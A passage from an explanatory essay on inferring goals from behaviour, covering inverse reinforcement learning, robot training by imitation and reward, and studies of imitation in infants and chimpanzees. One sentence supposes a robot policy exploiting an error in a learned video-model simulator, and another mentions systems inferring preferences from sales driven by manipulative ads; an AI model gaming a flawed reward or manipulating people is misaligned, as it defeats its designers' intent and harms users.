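| A: arrive soon | −5 | −8 | 0.18 |
| B: also visit the bakery | −5 | −8 + 5 = −3 | 0.73 |

Under A, for example, the probability of the long route is e^(−4) / (e^(−4) + e^(−2.5)), or about 0.18.

If the machine starts with even odds and sees her take the long route once, the probability of B rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.18), or 0.80. Each further long walk multiplies the odds for B by about 4, so the probability is 0.94 after two mornings and about 0.985 after three. If she takes the short route on the fourth morning, it falls to about 0.955.

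These probabilities depend heavily on the machine's starting assumptions. If it had initially given B a probability of 1%, three mornings would have raised that to only 39%. If it had assumed a sensitivity of 2 per minute instead of 0.5, one morning would have raised the probability from 50% to above 99%. The calculation also treats each morning as a new decision, although the woman may have chosen her route months ago and repeated it out of habit. And because it considers only A and B, it would count her walks as evidence for the bakery even if she took the long route for another reason, such as to avoid a dog on the short one.

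The machine could estimate the value of the bakery instead of choosing between fixed goals. If she took the long route on 8 mornings out of 10, the best-fitting value would be about 5.8 minutes. But if she took it on all 10, no finite value would fit best, because a larger one would always fit slightly better. The learner would then need prior beliefs, or a penalty for extreme values, to avoid an implausibly large estimate.

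Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as types of road and turn. For 7,403 held-out trips, the model predicted the route from its start and destination. The predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the quickest route. The learned preferences therefore improved the predictions, but most of the accuracy came from knowing the destination.

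A model's predictions also depend on where the randomness enters. Suppose there are three equally good routes to a destination, and two of them share their first stretch of road. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third. A model in which the driver chooses afresh at every fork gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. A learner using the wrong model could easily mistake the layout of the roads for a preference. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called a later variant of Ziebart and colleagues' model the most popular formulation of the problem at that time.

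This kind of learner also has a fixed training criterion, very close to the cloning learner's. Ziebart and colleagues choose the weights that make the recorded routes most probable, which amounts to minimising the logarithmic loss over whole routes. But the cloning learner can use any rule that predicts the turns correctly, while this one has to assign rewards and then plan, so it still has rewards to plan with when the bakery moves. A designer still has to choose the features, and a learner whose features cover only lanes, speeds and turns would have trouble accounting for a driver who avoids his old school.

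### From one goal to many

Ziebart and colleagues assumed that a driver's preferences about motorways and left turns don't depend on his destination, so one set of weights could cover every trip, with the destination supplied separately. Robot engineers do something similar when they train a single policy that takes the goal as an input. In *LA4VLA* (2026), each robot demonstration includes camera images, movements and a written instruction that specifies the goal. The learner predicts the movements from the images and the instruction. After training, a person can change the robot's goal by changing the instruction.

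Such a system can also learn from its failures. If a robot is told to put a cup on the left but puts it on the right, the attempt still demonstrates how to put the cup on the right. Reinforcement learning researchers call this technique hindsight experience replay.

Training for many goals still needs only one number, the average over all of them:

score = average over goals g of (expected reward for g when the policy is told g)

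A system can therefore have a single fixed training criterion and still pursue a different goal every minute. But averaging over tasks hides trade-offs. In a set of 24 equally weighted tasks, suppose a change to the policy cuts success on one task from 90% to 42% and raises it by 3 percentage points on each of the others. The average rises by nearly one point, so training favours the change. Whoever weighted the tasks equally chose, perhaps without noticing, to count this as an improvement.

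Demonstrations from several people raise the same issue, since the people may want different things. One courier might always take the quickest route while another stops to help anyone in trouble. *MORAL* (2021), short for Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning, presents a method for combining such demonstrations. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible weights for the different rewards, instead of fixing one set at the outset, and people can then steer it towards the balance they prefer. The researchers tested it on a simulated delivery task and a simulated emergency in which norms conflicted. This seems better than averaging the couriers' demonstrations, but the method still combines their rewards by weighting them, and weights can't express limits like the hospital's.

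Some agents set their own goals. Cédric Colas and other researchers call them autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". A typical autotelic agent picks a goal it can represent, such as an arrangement of blocks, tries to reach it, and rewards itself if it succeeds. It may prefer goals on which it is making progress. For example, if its success rate over a week stays at 98% for stacking two blocks and 0% for building an arch, but rises from 20% to 35% for stacking three blocks, it practises stacking three.

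This agent set its own goal of stacking three blocks, but people usually wrote the rule it uses to choose among goals and determined which goals it can represent. An agent that can only describe the positions of blocks cannot set itself the goal of learning the piano. A person can also influence what the agent chooses to practise, for instance by describing a goal it hadn't generated.

### Robots that start by copying

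Recent robots learn from both demonstrations and rewards. Engineers typically start with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. They train it on demonstrations, then let it practise, reinforcing what works. *RL Token* (2026) gives the usual reason for practice: a robot may discover faster or more precise ways of doing a task than anyone demonstrated. But every attempt on a real robot takes time and wears out the machine, so practice can't start from random movements.

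*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports success rates for a real robot before and after the practice stage:

| Task | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 22.0% | 68.0% |
| Duck | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push-T | 23.3% | 48.9% |
| Cup | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Average | 43.4% | 75.1% |

The engineers had only 40 to 200 demonstrations per task. The strongest rival system, π0.5, averaged 61.4%, 18 points better than their own robot scored after learning from demonstrations. The reward clearly helped in these tests, but a different pretrained model also made a large difference. Four tasks are too few to say which matters more in general.

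*Z-1* (2026) reports a smaller gain on a larger set of tasks, 24 simulated household chores from the RoboCasa benchmark. The engineers built the system on π0.5, trained it on public demonstrations, and then used a method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Average success rose by 13.2 percentage points to 80.6%. The method needs some success to start with, because if every attempt at a task fails completely and earns no reward, there is no better attempt to reinforce.

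These results fit the modest argument about imitation that Patel put to Sutton, who didn't accept it. Copying gave the robots a starting policy that sometimes worked, and training with reward then improved it a good deal. The results also fit part of what Sutton says, since the robots did much worse with copying alone than after practice.

Copying and learning from reward are also less separate than the two stages suggest. *RL Token* describes how a training method called RECAP produced π*0.6, a robot model from 2025. RECAP trains the model on demonstrations, on the robot's own attempts and on moments when a person stepped in to correct it, much as in DAgger. A second network estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected, and training gives more weight to the better ones. The model still learns to predict recorded actions, but they are labeled to show which are worth repeating.

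In *World-Gymnast* (2026), the robot's policy practises inside a learned video model of the world, and a model trained on images and text judges whether each attempt succeeded. This avoids wear on the robot, but both the video model and the judge can be wrong. A policy might learn to exploit a mistake in the video, such as a cup that a gripper can lift without touching. *VLAW* (2026) uses the robot's real attempts to improve the video model as well as the policy, which should remove some of these mistakes. *VLAW* reports consistent gains, though on only five categories of task.

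Reward can also change a robot's behaviour after training has ended. *VLRLA* (2026) describes a robot whose learned parameters stay fixed while it works. It chooses its next actions using inputs that include a history of its past actions and rewards. The researchers report that this improved its success, including on difficult tasks it had never seen. A low reward on the last attempt gives the robot evidence it can use to try something else without retraining.

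## Why behaviour alone does not settle what someone wants

A machine that infers goals from behaviour can only choose among the goals it considers. The machine that watched a woman walk to work considered two: that she only wants to arrive soon (goal A), or that she also values a visit to the bakery (goal B). After she took the long route on three mornings, it was nearly certain of B. It never considered goal C, that she only wants to arrive soon but believes the long route takes 3 minutes.

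### A mistake that looks like a taste

The table uses the same model of choice as before, in which each minute is worth 0.5 units of reward.

| Goal | Value of 5-minute route | Value of 8-minute route | Probability of long route, bakery open | Probability of long route, bakery closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: arrive soon | −5 | −8 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B: also visit the bakery | −5 | −8 + 5 = −3 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
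| C: arrive soon, with a false belief | −5 | −3 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

B and C predict her walks equally well. If the machine starts by giving all three goals the same probability, then after three long walks A has a probability of about 1% and B and C have about 50% each. B and C will still be equally probable after a thousand mornings. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her, because telling her once about the other route would save her 3 minutes a day under C, but under B she is already doing what she likes best.

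Closing the bakery distinguishes the two goals, because she would usually switch to the short route under B but has no reason to under C. Each long walk after the closure multiplies the odds for C over B by about 4, so three multiply them by about 64. This assumes that she knows the bakery has closed. She might also take the long route out of habit or because she likes the trees along it, and the closure wouldn't affect either reason. Having her time both routes could help, because she would then switch if she had goal C, but not if she walks that way for the trees.

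### Different rewards, same choices

Behaviour would be ambiguous even if she knew the town perfectly and never made a mistake. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this ambiguity degeneracy, and Ng and Russell's reward of zero for everything is an extreme case of it. But a learner that expects noisy choices can rule out the zero reward. If both routes had zero reward, she should take each about half the time, and ten long walks in a row would be very unlikely.

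Noise doesn't remove every ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a change called potential shaping, which they credit to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. It gives every place a number Φ, called its potential, and alters the reward for each step:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next place) − Φ(current place)

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Each step adds the potential of the place she reaches and subtracts the potential of the place she leaves. Over a whole walk, the potentials in between cancel. Without discounting, what remains is the same for every route with the same start and finish.

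Suppose the bakery is halfway along the long route and she doesn't discount, so γ is 1. Reaching the bakery is worth −4 for the walk plus 5 for the visit, which is 1. Going on to the office is worth −4, so the total is −3. Now suppose the bakery has a potential of −6, and home and the office each have a potential of 0. Reaching the bakery is then worth 1 − 6 = −5, and leaving it is worth −4 + 6 = 2. The total is still −3, so she still prefers the long route to the short one, which is worth −5. But someone who looked at the two new values separately would think she hated going to the bakery and liked leaving it.

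Another change moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action. If a route keeps her dry with probability 0.9, a designer can take 1 from the reward for arriving dry and add 9 to the reward for arriving wet. The expected reward changes by −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, so her choices stay the same.

Skalse and Abate proved that, for a given discount factor and environment, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of these changes and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. A machine can safely use either reward while the discount factor and the probabilities stay the same. If the discount factor or the probabilities change, the two rewards may lead to different behaviour, and none of the standard models of choice guarantees that the inferred reward is still right.

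### When her mistakes are unknown too

So far, the learner has had a correct model of how a person's wants lead to her actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a learner can infer about a person's wants from her behaviour without such a model.

The argument starts by assuming that the learner has a correct model of how the world works and has the person's policy π, which is what she would do in every situation. Watching her would add no information, because the learner can already predict her perfectly.

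They then describe the person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy, so it contains all her good sense, biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward fit her behaviour if

p(R) = π

The learner has to work backwards from π, the person's policy, to the right pair of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann place no restriction on the planner, so the theorem takes one line to prove. Any reward function fits π if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Even knowing the person's behaviour in every possible situation therefore rules out no reward function.

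They pay particular attention to three pairs that fit anybody:

| Reading | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Produces her behaviour whatever the reward |

If she is fully rational, she wants to do everything she does, including missing her train. A machine that assumed this would help her go on exactly as before. A machine that assumed she was anti-rational would try to stop her doing anything she normally does. If she is indifferent, nothing the machine did would matter to her.

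The machine can't solve the problem by choosing a cautious policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which that policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. The person's behaviour gives no reason to rule out that reward function.

Inferring what someone wants from their behaviour is even harder when the machine can influence them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention programs that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the sales that people really like the products. The same sales could also occur if the advertisements overrode people's judgement without changing what they wanted.

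### Why simplicity doesn't help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this here, measuring a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Any planner and reward that fit her behaviour become a program for her policy once we add a little code to apply the planner to the reward. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for her policy. Each of the three readings in the table adds only a few lines to that shortest program, so all three are about as short as a fitting pair can be.

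A sensible pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about her rationality, probably has to be longer, because it must contain enough information both to reproduce what she does and to work out how far each action falls short of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of her social security number, affects how much she will pay for something. A sensible pair has to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

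Suppose the indifferent reading takes 1,000,100 bits to describe and the sensible pair takes 1,010,000. A standard way of favouring simplicity halves a theory's starting probability for every extra bit. The indifferent reading then starts out 2^9,900 times as probable as the sensible pair. Since both predict the same behaviour, watching her cannot change this ratio.

The argument has some gaps. Length depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent one in which the sensible pair is a single character. The proofs cover only languages that can express operations such as "pick the highest" briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also don't prove that the sensible pair is longer, but support the claim with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people in the same culture, and even within one person. The claim seems likely, but the problem doesn't depend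 on it entirely, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes very little code. Simplicity can therefore hardly distinguish what the woman wants from the opposite. Reversing Goal C, for example, gives a woman who wants her walk to last as long as possible, believes the long route takes 3 minutes, and always picks what she thinks is worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't solve the problem. Neither does requiring a simple reward, because no reward is simpler than zero for everything. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude the three readings, but it would allow others that divide her policy between the two.

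This result shows only that simplicity isn't enough by itself. It leaves open whether adding a modest further assumption would be enough.

### Unlimited data

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made a less formal version of the argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only had to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wanted. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

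A machine that copies the walker perfectly takes the same 8-minute route and gets to the office no sooner than she does. To do better, it needs a model of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Machine learning researchers usually consider a more accurate model better, but a more accurate model of her behaviour doesn't identify the mistakes in it. Christiano therefore thinks the model of mistakes is the main part of the problem, and he expects it to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour.

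He also doubts that science will supply the answer. If there is a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, he thinks it is most likely something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone is looking for. A machine using that answer would treat a couple's use of contraception as a failure, even if they didn't want children.

Christiano accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, and the Pittsburgh taxi drivers in the previous section fit it well. He doubts that the method could handle designing a city or running a company.

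### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

Any model of human choice is likely to be imperfect, so it matters how much its errors affect what a machine learns. A 2022 paper by Skalse and Abate examines this for models that assume noisy choices. Suppose that in every situation a person takes the best action more often than any other, but her mistakes don't follow the pattern the learner expects. The most common noisy model will still lead the learner to a reward whose best policies are correct. If the learner is wrong only about the amount of noise, it will rank all policies correctly. These results assume unlimited data, and a wrong noise level can still mislead a machine that has watched a person for only three mornings. By contrast, the assumption that people always choose the best action tolerates no error.

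None of this helps with goal C, because a woman with that goal usually takes the worse route by her own standard.

Errors about the discount factor or the environment are more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that such an error, however small, can make the inferred reward very wrong. In 2022 they had presumed that a small error of this sort would do only a little damage.

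Potential shaping shows how this can happen. Suppose the machine assumes a discount factor of 0.99 for each stretch of road, but the woman doesn't discount at all. The table compares her real rewards with a second set, produced by giving the bakery a potential of 300.

| | Home to bakery | Bakery to office | Total at γ = 0.99 | Total with no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rewards | 1 | −4 | −2.96 | −3 |
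| Shaped rewards | 298 | −304 | −2.96 | −6 |

The short route is a single stretch worth −5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the real and the shaped rewards both make the long route better, so the machine has no basis for choosing the real set. Without discounting, the shaped rewards make the short route better. A 1% error about her discount factor therefore allows the machine to choose rewards that get her favourite route wrong.

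Errors about probabilities cause a similar problem. The changes to the rewards for arriving wet and dry cancel out if the chance of arriving wet is 10%. At 11% they no longer cancel out, and large enough changes could reverse her choice. Goal C resembles an extreme error of this sort, because the machine assumes that she plans with the real walking times when she is using false ones.

A small error in observing behaviour can matter too. If both routes took equally long, someone who slightly liked the bakery might walk past it on 50.1% of mornings, and someone who slightly disliked it on 49.9%. Miscounting a few mornings could lead an observer to mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate treat this mistake as the largest possible error, because their measure depends on how rewards rank policies and not on how much is at stake. That seems harsh if the person barely cares about the bakery,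 but a near-even split could also come from someone who cares a lot and chooses badly.

All these proofs concern the worst case. A reward of 298 for reaching a bakery is absurd, and a learner that considered only modest rewards wouldn't infer it. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, as long as the true reward remains among them. Their paper *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes experiments by Chan and colleagues, *Human irrationality* (2021), which found that wrong models of choice can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduce them.

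### Watching her in different surroundings

One reply is to collect more varied behaviour. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), distinguish two sources of ambiguity. One is the way rewards are written, such as the choice of unit and zero point. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but it does little harm. The other is observing a person in too few environments. They proved that a learner can remove this ambiguity by choosing the environments well, and that sometimes it needs only a few. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that most earlier research had used data from one fixed environment.

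Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) reached a similar conclusion for people whose choices are noisy in a particular way. If a learner sees the same person act under two different, known discount factors, or in environments that differ enough, it can recover her reward up to a constant. For example, the real and shaped rewards in the last table have the same total at one discount factor but different totals at another, so her choices under both could distinguish them.

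Both results assume that her wants stay the same across environments and that the learner knows how she turns them into choices. Amin and Singh assume that she chooses optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for someone who makes mistakes, even many environments may not be enough. If the woman keeps taking the long route after the bakery closes, the machine could conclude either that she has goal C or that she loves the bakery and hasn't noticed that it is shut. To choose between these, it needs an assumption about what she notices.

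### Learning how people go wrong

A learner could learn a model of people's mistakes instead of assuming one. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the approach relied on two assumptions. One was that the person is close to noisily rational, so the learner starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit her behaviour. The other was that the learner can train its model of the planner on examples where it already knows the reward.

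In the walking example, somebody could offer her money to reach the office as fast as possible. If she still took the long route, the machine would have evidence that she misjudges how long it takes. But the machine would have to assume that she wanted the money more than the bakery, and that she makes the same mistakes when nobody is paying her. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues themselves had significant practical difficulties learning biases this way.

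A learner that knows about a person's bias may even learn more from that person than from a rational one. *Human irrationality* gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, but her choice is informative only to a learner that knows she is an optimist.

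### Asking her, or looking inside

The easiest way to separate B from C is to ask the woman how long her walk takes. If she answers "three minutes", the machine has learned more than it could by watching her walk a thousand times, though it has to assume that she understands the question and answers honestly.

What people say about their own values is less reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change people's answers. In another study, some people reversed their earlier judgement after hearing arguments about which choice was rational. The theorem also applies to speech, because saying something is an action. A complete policy includes everything a person would say, and for any reward, some planner could produce those words.

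A learner that could observe a person's thoughts would have evidence about her goals that her policy doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and only four tens would beat it. Bob probably doesn't have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. If she wants money, she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, she has judged from his behaviour that he does have the four tens. Her call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

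If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could read her code to see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. That works only if the variable labelled as the probability of winning represents that probability. A human brain has no labelled variables, so the researcher would first have to find out what each pattern of activity represents.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

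People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A designer who wants a machine to learn goals by watching people has to build in some such assumptions.

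The assumptions can be fairly modest. One might be that people usually go after what they want rather than avoid it, which rules out the anti-rational reading. Another might be that if someone learns a fact and immediately changes her behaviour, her earlier behaviour was probably a mistake. Under this second assumption, if the woman in the stopwatch test times both routes and switches to the short one, the machine has strong evidence that she wanted to arrive soon all along. Without it, the machine could equally well conclude that timing the walk had changed what she wanted, because her behaviour fits both explanations.

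An explicit assumption can still be wrong, and a machine that relies on it may very confidently make a disastrous decision. Skalse and Abate therefore recommend that people examine an inferred reward carefully before using it. They also suggest combining behaviour with other data and choosing actions by methods that allow for possible errors in the reward.

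## How children and other animals learn goals from others

Both sides of the dispute cite how children and other animals learn. When Patel suggested in their interview that children start by imitating, Sutton answered, "No, of course not." He said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes to see what happens, and that nobody gives them examples of the right movements. According to Sutton, psychologists recognise basic processes for prediction and for trial and error, but "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation". He thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

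Patel replied with an argument from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes so many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, that no one could work them all out alone. Each generation has to copy its elders and perhaps improve a step or two. Sutton accepted this, but called copying a small addition to learning by trial and error and by prediction.

So Sutton makes two claims, that imitation isn't a basic process and that it adds little. The evidence is kinder to the first.

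In behavioural cloning, a machine's training data lists the actions it has to produce. A baby watching her mother speak sees lips moving, but not how to move her own muscles to do the same. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. If babies could solve it at birth, that would count against Sutton's first claim.

### Do newborns imitate?

In 1977 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies a few weeks old copied adults' facial and hand gestures. Many theories of social development came to depend on this finding. *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) tested it on 106 babies at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age. An adult showed each baby nine gestures, such as sticking out her tongue, looking sad or saying "mmm". The babies also saw two moving objects, a spoon coming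 through a tube and a box opening. The main analysis included 64 babies, after the researchers excluded those who slept or cried during a session.

A baby who sticks out her tongue at an adult doing the same may not be imitating, because she may stick out her tongue often anyway. The researchers therefore counted how often the babies made each gesture in response to all eleven displays. Babies stuck out their tongues more when they saw an adult do it than in response to seven of the other displays, but no more than when they saw an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. The babies made none of the nine gestures more often in response to the matching display than to every other display.

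The result depended on the choice of comparison. The data showed apparent imitation of tongue protrusion at 1 week and at 9 weeks when the open mouth was the only comparison, which is a common design, but the effect disappeared at every age when the same data were compared with the happy face instead.

Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listed 11 flaws that they thought had biased the experiment against finding imitation. They reanalysed the data and found that babies imitated tongue protrusion at all four ages. The original team, in *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020), called this reanalysis statistically liberal and pointed out that Meltzoff's team had devised it after the results were known. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* reports that most studies that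 found no imitation tested babies after their first week, when the ability might already have faded.

Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, combined 336 results from 33 groups of newborns. On average they found a fairly large effect, 0.68 standard deviations, but the studies disagreed widely. None of 13 differences in method explained the disagreement, whereas the institution the researchers worked at did help to predict the result. Either some laboratories do something right that nobody has written down, or they have found an effect that isn't there. (All seven authors had also worked on the 2016 experiment, so they weren't neutral either.)

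I would not base a theory on newborn imitation while the evidence is this disputed. But the dispute matters less to how children learn goals than its intensity suggests, because a baby can copy a tongue movement without learning a goal.

### Imitation as something learned

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues that children learn to imitate. She points out that babies stick out their tongues when they are excited, and that seeing an adult's tongue excites them, so the response can look like copying. In her account, babies learn to link seeing an action with doing it through ordinary associative learning. A baby sees her own hand close as she closes it, and adults often copy her expressions. After enough of these pairings, seeing an action can prompt the baby to do it.

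Heyes cites evidence that babies who are better at associative learning at 1 month imitate more at 9 months. Twin studies also link differences in imitation mostly to children's environments and only slightly to their genes. This evidence is indirect, but it supports much of Sutton's first claim because it suggests that imitation grows out of simpler processes that other animals share.

It doesn't support his second claim. Children also have to learn to read, and reading still adds a lot to what they know. Heyes herself thinks imitation is essential to human culture.

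### An act that nobody completed

Suppose a boy watches his father tap the lid of a jam jar on the table and then twist it off. If the boy copies the movement, he taps and twists, perhaps even on a jar with no lid. If he copies the result, he gets the jar open however he can. If he adopts the goal, he wants jars open, or wants the jam, and will pursue that goal when the next jar needs a different method. All three can look the same on the first jar, so experimenters have to find situations where they lead to different behavior.

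In 1995, Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do something, such as pull apart a small dumbbell while her hand kept slipping off the end. When children were then given the dumbbell, they tended to pull it apart. They can't have been copying the result, because they had never seen it, and copying the movement would have meant letting their own hands slip. When a mechanical device made similar movements, children were much less likely to complete the act.

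This is good evidence that toddlers can work out what someone is trying to do. It is weaker evidence that they adopt that person's goal, since pulling a toy apart once is fun and takes little effort. It also doesn't show that they know what the person wants. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* reports that children with and without autism were equally able to finish an experimenter's failed acts, and argues that the task measures their grasp of intentions but not necessarily of desires. A child may see that a woman means to pull the dumbbell apart without knowing why.

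### The lamp and the blanket

An experiment by György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király (2002) seemed to show even younger children reasoning about goals. An adult switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead, either with her hands free or while using them to hold a blanket round herself. The 14-month-olds who watched copied the head touch more often when her hands were free. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants looked for a reason for the odd method. On this account, the infants understood that an adult holding a blanket had to use her head, while they could use their hands. But when her hands were free, they assumed she had some reason for choosing her head, so the method was worth copying.

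Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suggested that the infants may have been distracted by the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket and missed what she did with her head. To test this, they repeated the two original conditions and added two more. In one, the adult was already wrapped up during five minutes of play beforehand, so the infants had time to get used to the blanket. In the other, her hands were free but there were bright red smiley faces on the table.

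| What the infants saw | Infants who copied the head touch |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 |
| Hands holding the blanket | 4 of 14 |
| Hands holding the blanket, after time to get used to it | 11 of 15 |
| Hands free, with smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 |

The result in the third row counts against Gergely's explanation. The adult's hands were just as busy, and the infants had longer to notice this, yet they copied her as often as when her hands were free. The fourth row is less informative, because 8 of 15 did not differ reliably from either of the original results.

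The study had only about 15 infants in each group, so its result is not conclusive, and five minutes of playing ball without hands may have made doing things without hands look like a game. But *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* also found no sign of this reasoning. Half of the 16-month-olds copied the head touch, whether the adult's hands were covered (10 of 20) or visible (5 of 10).

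Another theory was that infants lean on their hands to reach the lamp with their heads, so they copy an adult more easily when the adult's posture matches theirs. *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (Buttelmann and Zmyj, 2012) argues that the results behind this theory have other explanations. The theory also can't account for the infants who copied an adult whose hands were under a blanket.

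Every infant in Beisert and colleagues' experiment also touched the lamp by hand, so those who used their heads to turn it on were copying a movement they didn't need. The experiment shows that infants pick up unusual movements from adults, but it remains doubtful whether they do so by thinking about the adult's goal.

### Useless steps

Older children also copy movements they don't need. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed a puzzle box to 3- and 4-year-olds and to young wild-born chimpanzees at an African sanctuary. A person used a tool to get a reward out of the box, but some of the steps had no effect on the reward. The children and chimpanzees could see that these steps were useless when the box was clear, but not when it was opaque.

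The chimpanzees repeated the useless steps on the opaque box but mostly skipped them on the clear one, while the children repeated them on both. If the only aim was to get the reward, the chimpanzees did better.

The chimpanzees with the clear box copied a result, which psychologists call emulation. Chimpanzees naturally poke sticks into holes, so even with the opaque box they may have learned only where to poke and not copied the movements. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) reports a similar difference between chimpanzees and children in a task much like Meltzoff's. The chimpanzees mainly reproduced results, while the children often reproduced actions.

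The children's behaviour is harder to interpret. They may have assumed that an adult who bothers to do something has a reason, even if they can't see it. Or they may have picked up a different goal from the one the experimenters had in mind, which was to do the task the way the adult does it. Horner and Whiten suggest that children may be more susceptible to cultural conventions. Copying every step makes sense for conventions, because steps with no physical effect can still matter, as many parts of a birthday party do. A novice seal hunter also has to copy every step, because a novice can't tell which ones make the meat safe.

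Squirrels may be a poor guide to this part of human learning. Even chimpanzees, which are much more closely related to humans, handled the clear box differently from children.

### A wish for approval

Someone who defends the single objective can accept all these experiments and suggest that children may care what adults do because copying them helps the child get something it has wanted from birth. When Patel asked Sutton about reward, Sutton said that for an animal it is generally to avoid pain and acquire pleasure, and that he would add a component for understanding the environment better. He didn't mention other people's approval, but that could be another component.

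Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, divides the brain into a large part that learns during life and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies inborn drives and helps generate reward. Some of these drives are social. One, which he calls approval reward, makes a person feel good when she thinks someone she cares about approves of her, and it can work even when that person is absent. A girl who admires her older sister might feel proud of practising the violin because her sister would be impressed. After a few years, she might see herself as a musician and feel that playing well is her own goal.

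In Byrnes's account, people learn many goals from one another, but evolution supplies the rule that generates reward. In the simulations by Singh and colleagues, evolution-like selection likewise supplied the reward, and each agent learned the rest. The difference is that the reward in Byrnes's account depends on what a person believes about other people's opinions.

The lamp experiments are a small test of the cruder idea that children copy to please whoever is watching. In Beisert and colleagues' version, the adult left the room before the infant could touch the lamp, and more than half the infants in three of the four groups copied her anyway. However, each infant was sitting on a parent's lap, so someone was still watching. Byrnes can say that the thought of approval was enough to motivate them, but that is a sophisticated thought to attribute to a 14-month-old, and simple interest in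 an odd movement would be enough to explain the copying.

That flexibility weakens the theory, because if approval from an imagined admirer counts, a supporter can find approval behind almost any goal, much as an observer can find a reward function behind any behaviour. Better evidence would come from cases where children's copying and their wish for approval don't occur together, for example if they regularly took up the goals of people whose approval they didn't want.

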